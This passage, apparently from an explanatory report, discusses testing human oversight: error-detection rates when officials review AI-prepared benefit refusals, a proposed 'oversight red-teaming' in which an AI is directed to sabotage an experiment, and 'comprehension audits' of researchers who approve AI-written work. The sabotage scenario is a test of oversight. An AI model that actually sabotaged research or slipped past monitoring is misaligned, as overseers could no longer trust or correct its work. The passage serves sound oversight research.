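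The regulator might still want A for some work. If 5% of real refusals contain an error, then among 1,000 refusals A would report ten more of the faulty ones than B, but it would also raise 380 more false alarms, or 38 for each additional faulty refusal reported. That could be worthwhile if a second check takes five minutes and a missed error leaves a family unable to pay its rent.

Forty planted errors are also too few for precise figures. B's 70% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 55% to 82%. Reviewers who know that some files are tests may read more carefully than usual, and the tester can plant only the kinds of error she has thought of. If she mixes the test files into live work, she has to remove them before they affect anyone's benefit.

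AI companies could run a similar test on their own safeguards. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues called *oversight red-teaming*, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage an experiment and checks whether its oversight catches the sabotage. They note that this mainly tests automated oversight, not whether the people involved understand the work.

### Comprehension audits

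In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing directly whether researchers understand the work they approve. They worry that at AI companies where AI now writes most of the code, a researcher can approve work she could not explain. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and questions the people responsible for it. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Participants may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them.

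At least one person must be able to answer for each important aspect of the work. The team doesn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the field knows. The auditor checks whether the team understood the work when they approved it, and the company gives little notice of the audit so people can't cram. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, it may withdraw earlier releases.

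The auditors would examine only a sample of contributions. If the sample were random and 25% of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits would have a 1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. The method is therefore much better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than at finding one team that has lost track of its work.

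The meetings for 17 audits would take about 26 hours in total, but the audits require much more than meetings. Auditors need specialist expertise, training like a new employee's, and months of access to the company's code and plans. They must study each contribution before the meeting, and the company may have to delay a release afterwards. When an expert leaves, the colleagues who extend her work would have to learn it within a set period, perhaps two months. People who are nervous or speak English as a second language may also understand more than they manage to explain. Bodkin and colleagues ask auditors to allow for this and want failures kept out of performance reviews, but colleagues whose release is on hold may still hold a failure against the person.

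Nobody has yet shown that different auditors would give the same team the same grade, or that teams who pass make fewer mistakes. The proposal also tests the people who did the work, not the outsiders who review it. But a benefit agency could borrow the method at little cost by picking a few signed refusals at random each month and asking the official who signed each one, without letting her look at the AI's summary, which payslips she relied on and what would have made her pay the claim.
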